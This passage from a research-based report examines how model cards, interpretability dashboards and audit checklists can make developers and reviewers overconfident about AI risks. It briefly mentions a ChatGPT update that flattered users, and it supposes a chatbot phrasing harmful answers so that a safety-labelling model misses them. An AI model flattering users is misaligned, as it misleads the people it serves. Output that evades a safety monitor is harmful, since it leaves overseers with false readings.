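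Copying was also common among the 9,668 cards that had a risk section. Those cards contained at most 2,672 different risk sections, so at least seven in ten repeated another card's text word for word.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues independently found almost the same figure in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), a study of open-source AI. They examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face, discarding placeholder text such as "More information needed". Of these models, 15.9% came with an evaluation of performance and 2.2% with a description of risks.

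The developers of the other 98% have no list of risks, so an incomplete one cannot mislead them. They may be overconfident for other reasons, but a section that still contains the template's placeholder is visibly empty. Most of the models are also very different from the products of leading laboratories. Individuals had contributed nearly nine in ten of them, and only about one in twenty had a further application built on it. The risk section is also hard for one person to complete. Chakraborti and colleagues note that Hugging Face's own survey found it the longest and most difficult part of the card to complete, and that the site's guidelines divide the work among developers, managers and experts on social effects.

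*Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), using data from October 2022, found sections on risks and limitations in 17% of cards, and in 39% of the 100 most downloaded. When Rao and colleagues processed the same cards for their catalogue, they found actual risks in more than one in eight, compared with about one in fifty in 2024. They suspect that many newer models are adaptations whose developers reuse the original text.

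To build the catalogue, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract individual risks from the cards. It found 37,401 mentions, which they reduced to 2,863 distinct risks. They then compared the mentions with 967 risks from researchers' published frameworks and 869 incidents in a database of news reports about harm from AI.

Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic output (44% of mentions) and about models that malfunction or lack some ability (37%). These were real problems, since they accounted for 27% and 24% of the incidents. The other categories compare as follows:

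| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. The developer of one text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" without adding that someone might use those faces to deceive people. Other entries were even vaguer, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". These technically cover many failures but are unlikely to bring any specific one to mind.

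These percentages describe what people wrote about and what reporters covered, so they are a poor guide to how likely each harm is, and nobody has a complete list of AI risks to compare them with. The 37,401 mentions include every copy, so a few popular cards may have shaped the developers' column. The incident column also has gaps, because a deepfake scam makes a good news story while a slow decline in the quality of jobs may never appear as an incident. For this reason, Rao and colleagues regard researchers' attention to social and economic harm as far-sighted.

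Chakraborti and colleagues also studied which developers describe risks, using 7,092 models with known size and public training data and adjusting for popularity, team size and other factors. The odds that a card covered risks were about two and a half times as high if it also reported an evaluation, so developers who test their models seem more willing to write about the flaws. But among 789 language models in a public ranking based on six standard tests, the odds of documenting risks roughly halved with each standard deviation of extra accuracy. This result rests on only about 70 models that documented any risks.

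Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a high score may lead developers to assume their model will do well in general and to see less need to look for failures. That would fit the fault-tree experiments, because six test results are easier to think of than situations nobody tested. But the researchers did not ask developers how safe they thought their models were. Developers competing for a place in the ranking might also have had less time to write documentation.

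### Unwritten knowledge and longer lists

Developers may know about a risk and still leave it off a model card. The people Nunes and colleagues studied discussed harms that they left out of their cards. A developer may also omit a risk because it seems too obvious to mention, or because a lawyer objected. Counting what cards contain therefore can't show how many developers are falsely confident.

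Knowing about an omitted risk may protect people less than one would expect, though. Every mechanic in the car experiment presumably knew that ignition systems fail, but they gave this too little weight when the ignition branch was missing from the page. A developer who knowingly leaves misuse off a card may similarly underestimate it when rereading the card months later.

Lists can also exaggerate a risk by splitting it into several entries. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when a fault tree showed them as two branches instead of one. Extra detail within a branch made little difference. A card that splits bias into unfair treatment, toxic output and uneven accuracy, but gives misuse a single line, may therefore make bias seem larger than it is. Covering bias at length under one heading would probably distort judgement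 less.

A list can also alarm people by being long. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by explaining how improbable each kind of leak is, and whose listeners think, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." They suggest this effect is possible but did not measure it. It may partly explain why developers who read RiskRAG's long reports became less sure of their choices, and the risk checklists that auditors use might have the same effect.

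A team with an incomplete list of risks can underestimate the overall risk, overestimate it or, by luck, get it about right. If its card lists forty minor risks and omits one serious one, the team might overestimate the total danger and still underestimate the serious risk, and it would probably spend the weeks before release working on the minor ones.

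## Why explanations and dashboards feel like understanding

A team can list every serious risk of its model and still be unable to say why the model behaves as it does. People often think they understand how something works better than they can actually explain it, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion tends to shrink when people try to write the explanation down. Documentation could therefore reduce developers' false confidence if they have to explain how the system produces a behaviour, but could reinforce it if they only have to name the behaviour and report the model's score.

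Most of the evidence on writing explanations comes from students and online volunteers who thought about everyday objects such as zippers and pens. The evidence on charts and dashboards applies more directly to AI developers, because the main experiments included people who build machine-learning models.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) sets out their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way, and their ratings were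 lower after writing the explanations than before.

General overconfidence can't fully explain this. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, note that the original effect was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories. People who say they can cook pasta or name the capital of Peru are usually right. They have done it before, and they know what a complete answer looks like. But few people have ever had to explain how a zipper works, and it is hard to tell when such an explanation is complete.

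Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people who can name the parts of a device may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A developer who can name a chatbot's input filter, language model and output filter may make the same mistake. The developer can know these names without knowing what happens when a dangerous request gets past the input filter.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three online experiments, and in two of them added a group who explained nothing and instead typed out a description of a bedroom. These were the average falls on a seven-point scale:

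| What participants did between the two ratings | Fall when all items were devices | Fall when items included snow, earthquakes and trade |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the item they were rating | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Explained a different item | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Typed out the description | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Simply being asked twice made people more modest. In one experiment, explaining an item lowered its rating by only 0.17 of a point more than typing did, and in the other by only 0.06. Control groups in earlier research usually showed no fall, so the typing result may partly reflect how Meyers and colleagues ran the task. More people also seem to have dropped out of the groups that wrote explanations, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even so, a developer who hopes to cure overconfidence by writing a few paragraphs should expect a small effect.

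In the second row of the table, people who had tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings for helicopters and snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing at one explanation makes people doubt their knowledge in general. This could help a developer who struggles to explain one safeguard and then questions the others. But a developer who feels less sure after writing an explanation has not necessarily found out which part of the system they misunderstand.

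### Names, scores and mechanisms

People may overestimate how well they understand something partly because they answer an easier question. When asked how well they understand a stapler, they may think about how to use it, which they know, and ignore how its parts drive and bend the staple. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices. Half saw each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw the parts rated theirs at 4.22, although nobody had explained anything. In a second experiment, students who answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms gave lower ratings than those who answered questions about what devices are for, and neither group received feedback on its answers.

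Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested the same idea with the original procedure. From the start, they told some of their 83 students to rate how well they understood a device's physical workings. This removed the illusion for a hand-operated air pump and reduced it for a zipper. To encourage deeper explanations, they also had some students compare each device with similar ones before explaining it. The explanations stayed shallow, but ratings fell further, at least for the zipper. Comparing devices cannot have inflated the students' first ratings, which they had already given, but it may have helped them notice how little they knew.

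Zemla and Corral describe an earlier experiment in which people rated how well they understood a political policy, then either explained how it would work or listed reasons for it. Explaining lowered their ratings, but listing reasons didn't. A safety case can be written in either way. A team might list reasons to think its model is safe, such as its test results, its output filter and the lack of harm from earlier versions. Or the team might follow a dangerous request through the system and explain what would stop it at each stage, and why. If the policy result applies to developers, only following the request through the system would make them less sure that they understand their system.

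Most of the original model card template asks for names, facts and scores. The table below uses an invented model that answers customers' questions for an online shop:

| Part of the card | What a developer might write | A question about mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Answers questions about orders and refunds | What stops it from promising a refund the shop doesn't offer? |
| Training data | 200,000 past support conversations | Which of the human agents' bad habits has it picked up? |
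| Factors | Less accurate in Spanish | Why is it less accurate in Spanish? |
| Results | 94% of answers correct | What do the other 6% have in common, and what causes them? |
| Ethical considerations | May give biased answers | What in a customer's message would set off a biased answer? |

The "factors" part comes closest to covering mechanism, because a developer has to name the conditions under which the model gets worse. But the developer can complete the card even if nobody knows why those conditions matter.

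The middle column contains facts, figures and accounts of what the team did, and people judge their knowledge of such things fairly well. The developer may therefore be right to feel sure of every entry. But this confidence may spread to the questions in the right column, which the template omits. That spread is an inference, since Zemla and Corral's participants were students who rated their understanding of kites and air fryers.

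Adding a question about mechanism to a template would create its own problems. Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large neural network, so an honest developer would often have to write "we don't know". That answer is worth recording, but with repetition it could become as automatic as any other standard phrase. Developers might also write a fluent but wrong explanation, or have a language model draft one, and so avoid the effort that would show them what they don't understand.

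Access to information may be enough to create an illusion of understanding. Zemla and Corral cite experiments in which people believed they understood something better when they had access to the internet, or when they learned that scientists understood it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get. A detailed system card on a company's internal website might have a similar effect on employees who haven't read it.

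*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* reports a 2024 experiment in which researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others. The ratings that the more powerful group gave their own understanding fell further over the course of the task, which suggests they had overestimated it by more. If this also happens in companies, an executive who approves a launch may overestimate their understanding of the model by more than the people who built it do.

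In all of these experiments, people rated how well they understood something, not how safe they thought it was. Someone who has no idea how a lift works can still have good reason to ride in it, such as its long record of safe journeys. A developer's sense of understanding causes false confidence only if it lowers their estimate of the risk. Experiments on charts come closer to testing this, because some of the researchers asked whether the model was ready to use.

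### Data scientists and their charts

People may feel they have learned something from a picture even when it adds no information. In one study that Zemla and Corral cite, people rated their understanding of brain findings higher when they saw brain images than when they saw a bar graph of the same information. In another, people who watched a short video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

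Many of the charts developers use to understand their own models come from interpretability tools, which show what influenced a model's predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether such tools helped data scientists find faults. They trained models on 1994 American census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and used two popular tools. One trains a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough that each input's effect can be shown on its own chart. The other, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a more complex model's predictions.

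The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, as can happen when someone fills in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and charts and answered questions related to each problem.

The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. But they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four noticed something wrong with the ages. One of the others saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The exercise did help with some problems. Ten participants questioned whether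 a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

A survey of 197 data scientists followed. When asked what the scores on the charts meant, 2% to 6% described them accurately, depending on the chart, and roughly half got them wrong. Others repeated the axis label, much as a developer might copy a metric's name into a model card.

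About half of the respondents saw charts that the researchers had scrambled so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These respondents were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above the middle of the scale. Respondents with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately.

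Respondents who wanted to deploy the model may have been right. It classified about nine in ten people correctly, even though the scrambled charts misdescribed it, and some respondents said they relied on its performance figures or their own experience. It is more worrying that the nonsensical charts lowered confidence in the model without making people more cautious about using it. A team could similarly become less sure of its model while writing a system card and release it anyway.

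The survey had no group without charts, so it couldn't show whether the tools had made anyone's judgement worse. People who felt they understood the charts did tend to read them more accurately. Confidence was therefore a fair guide to whether someone could read a chart, but reading a chart is only part of understanding the model behind it.

### Testing the feeling of understanding

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training. Participants played private lenders on a website where a model predicted which borrowers would miss a payment. They saw a table of loan requests, with details that raised the predicted risk shaded red and those that lowered it blue. Forty people took part supervised by video call, and 107 did so alone online. After exploring the table, they wrote 50 to 100 words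 on how the model worked, tried to predict its output in eight cases, and saw how many they had got right.

| When they rated their understanding, from 1 to 7 | Supervised | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without shading | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
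| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Their early ratings were too generous. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's self-ratings by 0.65 of a point, several times the drop Meyers and colleagues saw in people who only typed and rated themselves again. The online group's drop was small enough to be due to chance. The supervised participants were watched and wrote for about 11 minutes, while the online participants wrote for less than seven. A developer who fills in a template alone the evening before a launch is probably more like the online group.

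The online participants became much less confident only after they saw their test results. Taking the test hadn't been enough, because wrong predictions felt much the same as right ones. Few model cards give developers similar feedback. Developers describe what the model does without having to predict its responses to eight new inputs and compare those predictions with the actual outputs.

### An experiment with dashboards

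Harmanpreet Kaur, who led the 2020 study, later ran an experiment with the comparison group that study lacked. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a version of the same census data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had no interpretability tool, only some basic code, a link to a program that could explain predictions, and optional hints. Two groups had charts, and two others had interactive dashboards, made by Microsoft and Google, that let them filter people, change someone's details, and see how the prediction changed.

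| Group | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Each question had five possible answers, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The practitioners with charts and dashboards scored barely higher.

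Kaur and colleagues expected the dashboards to make people think harder about the model. People reported more effort, but they seem to have spent it navigating the controls. One described "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Dashboard users finished as quickly as the people with static charts and were no more accurate. The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People with no tool wrote more of their own code, read more of the documentation, and had to work out what to look at.

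The group without tools was also less confident, both in its answers and in whether the model was fit for real use. Across all 119 people, those who scored higher tended to be less confident and more inclined to suspect errors. The correlations were weak, and some of the pattern may reflect the difference between the groups, since the people without tools were both more accurate and more cautious. Still, a manager who trusted the most confident person in the experiment would often have picked someone who was wrong.

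The size of the gap warrants some caution. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and mailing lists and paid each $25 regardless of score, so those who could find a plausible answer on a chart had little incentive to look further. Working without a tool took the most effort, and the least motivated people in that group may have dropped out, although the final groups were similar in size. A developer whose own product was at stake might use the same dashboard much more carefully.

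Experience helped less than it did in the 2020 survey. Practitioners who had used such tools more were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that stood out on the chart, but they were no less likely to settle for a plausible answer in general. Experience may teach people to distrust a striking chart without leading them to investigate further.

### Monitoring and evaluation dashboards

The displays in these experiments explained individual predictions by small models that worked on tables of data. Developers of large language models watch dashboards that may instead show how often the model refuses requests, how many conversations a filter has flagged, how users rate the answers, or how a new version compares with the last one on a set of tests. None of the experiments included a display of this kind, so what follows is inference.

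The trouble with axis labels probably carries over to dashboards. Suppose a dashboard has a line called "harmful responses", which has fallen from 0.4% to 0.2% since the last update. If another model labels the responses, the line will fall when the chatbot causes less harm, but also when it phrases harmful answers in a way the labelling model misses, or when more people use it for harmless tasks such as recipes. The dashboard will look the same in each case, so an engineer who can't explain how the system produces the number can't tell which of these happened.

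Trust in popular tools may also extend to dashboards. In the 2020 study, some data scientists relied on charts they didn't understand because so many other people used them. A company's official dashboard has a similar standing, especially among staff who joined after the measurements were chosen. In one well-known case, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that flattered users, after giving favourable metrics more weight than testers' doubts.

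Using a dashboard for a long time could help a developer understand it better or make them check it less carefully. Kaur's practitioners spent a few minutes with unfamiliar data, while a developer may look at the same dashboard every morning for a year and learn what its numbers mean. But the developer may also stop looking closely at a light that has always been green. People who rely on a decision aid tend to miss problems it doesn't flag, which is known as automation bias, and a long period without warnings would encourage this. Chromik's participants corrected themselves when they saw their test results, but someone watching a dashboard gets no such feedback until a fault is discovered some other way, perhaps through a customer's complaint.

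The 2024 result is hardest to apply when people can't realistically work without a display. Practitioners who had no tool could examine a table of census records themselves, but nobody can read several million conversations a day. A team that switched off its dashboard would probably know less about its model. The practical comparison is between a team that only watches the summary and one that also reads some of the conversations behind it. If the summary shows that 0.2% of responses are harmful, a developer could read 200 conversations that the labelling model marked as safe. Finding even two harmful ones would suggest a rate of about 1%, several times the reported figure.

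## How checklists change the judgement of auditors

In three experiments, auditors who completed a checklist judged a company's accounts more leniently than auditors without one, even when the accounts came from a real fraud. But the research is mixed. Some aids helped auditors find more faults, and at least one made them rate the risk of fraud higher.

Auditors are more like the people who review a model card than the people who write it, so these results are stronger evidence about a compliance colleague who checks a card before a launch than about the engineer who wrote it.

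### Automation bias

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a decision aid, leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid without checking it, or despite better information that contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, watching gauges and a map and pressing the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had a computer that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions at another six. These students knew that the computer was fallible and that the gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six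 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the computer, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

These students underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently rely too much on an aid even while underrating it, so reminding developers that a document is imperfect may not stop them from relying on it. The computer did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

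Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to doubt.

Auditors can make errors of both omission and commission with a paper checklist, even though it cannot sound an alarm. An auditor makes an error of omission by looking only for the problems on the list and missing one that isn't there, much as people in the fault-tree experiments underrated the causes missing from their diagram. An auditor who approves doubtful-looking accounts because every box is ticked makes an error of commission.

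### A checklist that could not reveal the problem

In *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker tested whether a checklist could sway auditors on a question it did not cover. Their 55 participants worked in two Dutch offices of one of the world's four largest accounting firms and had an average of five years' experience. Each played the external auditor of an invented company and judged two accounting treatments that were aggressive but did not explicitly break a rule. An earlier draft, *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (2013), includes the full cases.

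In the first case, the company owned a patent that had lost value. The company could have sold it for €11 million after costs, but management valued it at €9 million, its estimate of what the patent would earn in use. This raised the year's loss on the patent from €1 million to €3 million. The managers had already missed their bonus for that year, and taking a large loss in a bad year makes it easier to report good profits later.

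In the second case, the company was building a terminal. It booked €11.25 million of profit on the project that year by assuming the work would cost €100 million in total, although costs had exceeded the plan in both earlier years. The company was struggling to meet the terms of a bank loan at the time.

Half of the auditors completed a checklist before judging each case. The researchers took the items from a real checklist for international accounting standards, with 14 for the patent and 11 for the terminal. For each item, the auditor ticked whether the accounts disclosed a particular fact. These are some of the items, next to what the accounts contained:

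| Item on the checklist | What the accounts disclosed | What a tick left open |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the patent's value | Value in use | Whether management should have dropped the sale value it used in 2008 |
| Discount rates, current and previous | 11.7%, up from 10.2% | Whether the higher rate, which lowers the value, was justified |
| Method for measuring progress on the terminal | Costs so far as a share of the expected total | Whether €100 million was still realistic |
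| Possible liabilities | A €5 million pollution claim | Whether the company would probably have to pay it |

The auditors then rated each treatment from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). Those who had completed the checklist rated the patent treatment 6.2 on average, while the others rated it about 4.2. The averages for the terminal were 5.8 and 4.2.

The checklist should not have changed anyone's rating, because both groups had the same accounts and the company had made the relevant disclosures whether or not its accounting was fair. In the terms used earlier for model cards, P(D|F) equalled P(D|not F), so a fully ticked checklist was no evidence of whether the accounting was fair.

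The researchers also varied who had hired the auditor. Some auditors worked for the company's management, which had prepared the accounts, and others for an independent audit committee drawn from its supervisory board. These were the average ratings:

| Who hired the auditor | Patent, no checklist | Patent, checklist | Terminal, no checklist | Terminal, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 3.77 | 6.93 | 3.69 | 6.57 |
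| Audit committee | 4.67 | 5.46 | 4.67 | 4.92 |

Nearly all of the effect came from the auditors hired by management. Among those working for the audit committee, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Van Rinsum and colleagues argue that a satisfactory checklist gave auditors a justification for the opinion their client wanted. They cite earlier research in which auditors favoured their clients more when they could still feel objective. Without a checklist, the auditors hired by management were, if anything, slightly stricter than those working for the audit committee. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, some of that strictness may have been due to chance, which would make the checklist's effect look larger than it was.

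The auditors do not seem to have noticed that the checklist made them more lenient. In a questionnaire afterwards, those hired by management gave almost the same answer with a checklist (5.36 out of 7) as without one (5.38) when asked whether they had looked at the accounting very critically. They also found the accounting about equally aggressive in both conditions, although they accepted it more readily with a checklist. The checklist users were no more comfortable with their judgement than those without one.

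Completing the checklist may have mattered more than the answers. Some auditors ticked "no" for several items, but the number of "no" answers was unrelated to how acceptable they found the accounting. This evidence is weak because it comes from 27 people. The finding fits what van Rinsum calls a "box-ticking mentality" in an article for the Rotterdam School of Management (2017).

The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment can't show that the lenient auditors were wrong. They were rating whether the treatments were acceptable under the accounting standards, and a list of clauses from those standards may have led them to apply the standards literally. The evidence still would not justify this change in judgement, but the auditors might have adopted a narrower criterion without changing their view of how risky the accounts were.

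### The reviewer of a model card

Someone who checks that every section of a model card is filled in does much the same task as these auditors. Suppose a company requires each card to report a test of whether the model will help with cyberattacks. The reviewer can tick that item even if the team tested the model without the software tools that customers will give it, or with a handful of requests it had already learned to refuse. As with the patent, naming a poorly chosen method still satisfies the item.

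The auditors' questionnaire suggests that a reviewer could notice the weak test and approve the card anyway. If the auditors' behaviour carries over to AI, training reviewers to spot weak tests would not be enough, because a reviewer who spots one could still cite the card's completeness as a respectable reason to let it pass.

The reviewer's position in the company would then matter as well. A compliance colleague who reports to the head of the product is like an auditor hired by management, since both answer to someone who wants a favourable opinion. The same checklist might do less harm if the reviewer reported to an independent board committee. The developers see only the approval, so they may never learn which kind of review they received.

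AI reviewers may be more vulnerable than auditors, who train in professional scepticism and can face legal consequences for approving bad accounts, because reviewing model cards is a new job with few settled standards. But they may be less vulnerable if they helped test the model and know things about it that the card omits. One small piece of evidence from AI development is that DocML, which warned developers about empty sections of a model card, did not help them correct more of the planted errors.

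### Checklists for fraud

Checklists of "red flags", or warning signs of fraud, are meant to help with the judgement that auditors have to make, so one would expect them to do better than a disclosure checklist, which was never meant to reveal aggressive accounting.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a company that the American securities regulator had pursued for fraud. Auditors who used a standard risk checklist, organised by the categories in the auditing standard of the time, rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. The lower ratings were the worse judgement because the fraud was real.

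Some auditors also received a standard programme of audit procedures. They designed less effective tests for fraud than those who planned from scratch, but were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Rating the risk higher did not lead auditors to plan better tests, but it did make them more willing to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore make auditors less likely to seek a specialist's help. If AI companies work in a similar way, a developer whose template produces a "low" rating for some danger might see no reason to ask an outside expert about it.

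An experiment that used only a fraudulent company can't show whether the checklist lowered auditors' risk ratings for all companies. If it did, auditors would be more wrong about the frauds but might be more accurate about the honest companies. An earlier experiment by Karen Pincus, published in 1989, included both kinds of company. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes its result: a red-flag questionnaire made no significant difference to auditors' ratings when there was no fraud, but lowered their ratings when there was. The questionnaire therefore made auditors worse at distinguishing fraudulent companies from honest ones.

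Pincus suggested two possible reasons. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant facts, stopping at the ones it listed. Or they may have weighed good, neutral and bad signs evenly, while auditors without it concentrated on the bad ones. A model-card template that gives a model's strengths and failures the same space could have the second effect too.

Wood tested a third explanation, called dilution, in which irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of relevant ones. She asked 140 senior auditors from Big Four firms to rate the likelihood of fraud at a fictional textbook publisher, from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). Some read only relevant facts. Others also read irrelevant ones, such as that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays and that last year's audit had come in slightly under budget. Half of the auditors had a checklist of red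 flags to complete.

| What the auditors had | Average rating, strong signs of fraud | Average rating, weaker signs |
|---|---|---|
| Red-flag list, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 5.58 |
| Red-flag list, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 4.82 |
| No list, relevant facts only | 6.07 | 5.61 |
| No list, irrelevant facts added | 6.60 | 5.37 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the ratings by an average of 0.63 among auditors with the list, while ratings rose by 0.15 among the others. Wood concludes that the list made auditors more prone to dilution because they compared the company with a typical fraud and took every mismatch as a good sign.

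The evidence against the list is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A difference of this size, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Part of it arose because auditors without a list became more suspicious after reading irrelevant facts about the riskier version of the company, which dilution cannot explain. When all the facts were relevant, the list raised ratings of the riskier version by almost a point. Auditors with the list also separated the two versions by 1.4 to 1.7 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.2 points for those without it. That advantage could also be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to Pincus's result.

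If dilution affects readers of AI documents, the effect would be strongest with long system cards. A page of irrelevant facts about file formats, licences and supported languages might make a troubling safety test result seem less troubling to a reader who is comparing the model with a mental picture of a dangerous one. Experience may protect against this. Wood cites earlier research in which irrelevant facts swayed senior auditors but not partners and experienced managers.

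A low risk rating can also affect later work. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment in which auditors predisposed to a low rating were less sceptical during later fieldwork than auditors who knew nothing about the risk of fraud. A developer who reads "low risk" at the top of a draft card might similarly ask fewer questions about an odd result the following week.

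### Forms that already contain an answer

Audit firms often give their staff a risk form that already contains last year's ratings and evidence. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested how this affects the current year's assessment. They gave 111 staff auditors new facts about a client and asked them to rate 19 risks, 14 of which had gone up or down since the previous year. Some auditors received a blank form, while others received one that already contained last year's answers. Every auditor could look up last year's ratings in a separate file.

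In a 2018 study, Bonner, Majors and Ritter found that auditors with prefilled forms changed fewer of the 14 ratings in the right direction than auditors who had to write down their own answers. Both groups had the same information, but those with prefilled forms could leave an answer as it was. An added instruction from the firm removed the harm, so prefilling does not inevitably cause it.

Bonner and Majors considered three reasons why people might leave an old answer alone. They may assume that their firm would accept this if they were unsure. They may expect to regret a wrong answer less if they left it in place than if they introduced it themselves. Or they may want to save effort. The auditors' beliefs and goals supported the first and third explanations, but measures of regret showed no effect.

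A team that starts from the previous model's card is in much the same position as the auditors, with the old ratings on the page and the evidence about the new model elsewhere. The auditors left the old answers in place even after reading the new facts, which suggests that a laboratory with excellent test results could also keep the old ratings.

Prefilled forms make assessments lag behind changes in risk, so an auditor may miss a fall as easily as a rise. A missed fall leads only to unnecessary testing. But if each new model can do more than the last, a team that keeps the old misuse ratings will usually underestimate the danger.

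For risks that had not changed, auditors with prefilled forms were more accurate than those with blank ones. Bonner and Majors chose cases in which most risks had changed, so prefilled forms might do better overall in a year with fewer changes. Likewise, copying the previous model card could be sensible after a minor update but misleading after the developers have given the model access to the internet. Bonner and Majors note that an inspector might have to repeat most of a risk assessment to discover that an auditor had missed a change. A reviewer would find it just as hard to tell an outdated sentence in a model card from a current one.

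### Aids that helped

Some aids helped auditors. Van Rinsum and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Bierstaker and Thibodeau in which auditors who used a questionnaire about internal controls (a company's procedures for preventing errors and theft) identified more weaknesses than auditors without one. They also describe a study by Lowe and Reckers in which auditors had to think about the harm that could follow if they approved the accounts. This made them more willing to insist that a reluctant client write down the value of obsolete stock.

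The 2015 experiment *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors’ fraud risk judgments* compared two aids. Standard guidance explains fraud by three conditions: pressure, opportunity and a way for people to justify it to themselves. A fuller model adds a fourth, the skills to carry it out. Of the 89 auditors who took part, those who used the fuller model rated the risk higher, as we would expect from the fault-tree experiments. But a higher rating is an improvement only if the auditors had been rating the risk too low. An aid that raised ratings equally for honest and dishonest companies would leave auditors no better at telling them apart.

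*Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact on audit programs* (Mock and Turner, 2005) examined two years of real audits under a standard that required auditors to document fraud risks. The auditors changed their procedures or staffing in 20% of the first year's audits and 31% of the second year's, and the risk factors they had documented significantly influenced those changes. This shows that documents can be connected to decisions, which the studies of AI developers could not test. But an auditor who finds something alarming will probably both write it down and change the plan, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without the documentation requirement.

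Many of these results fit the pattern that lists help people find things but are less reliable for combining the findings into an overall judgement. A weakness in a company's controls is a separate fact that an auditor can check after reading a question about it. The likelihood of fraud depends on how 20 facts fit together, and a list of them doesn't show how much each one matters. The studies of AI developers fit the first part of this pattern, but they did not test how well lists support overall judgements.

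The pattern has exceptions. Wood's list seems to have helped when every fact was relevant, and van Rinsum and colleagues mention a checklist that improved auditors' probability estimates by helping them recall what they knew.

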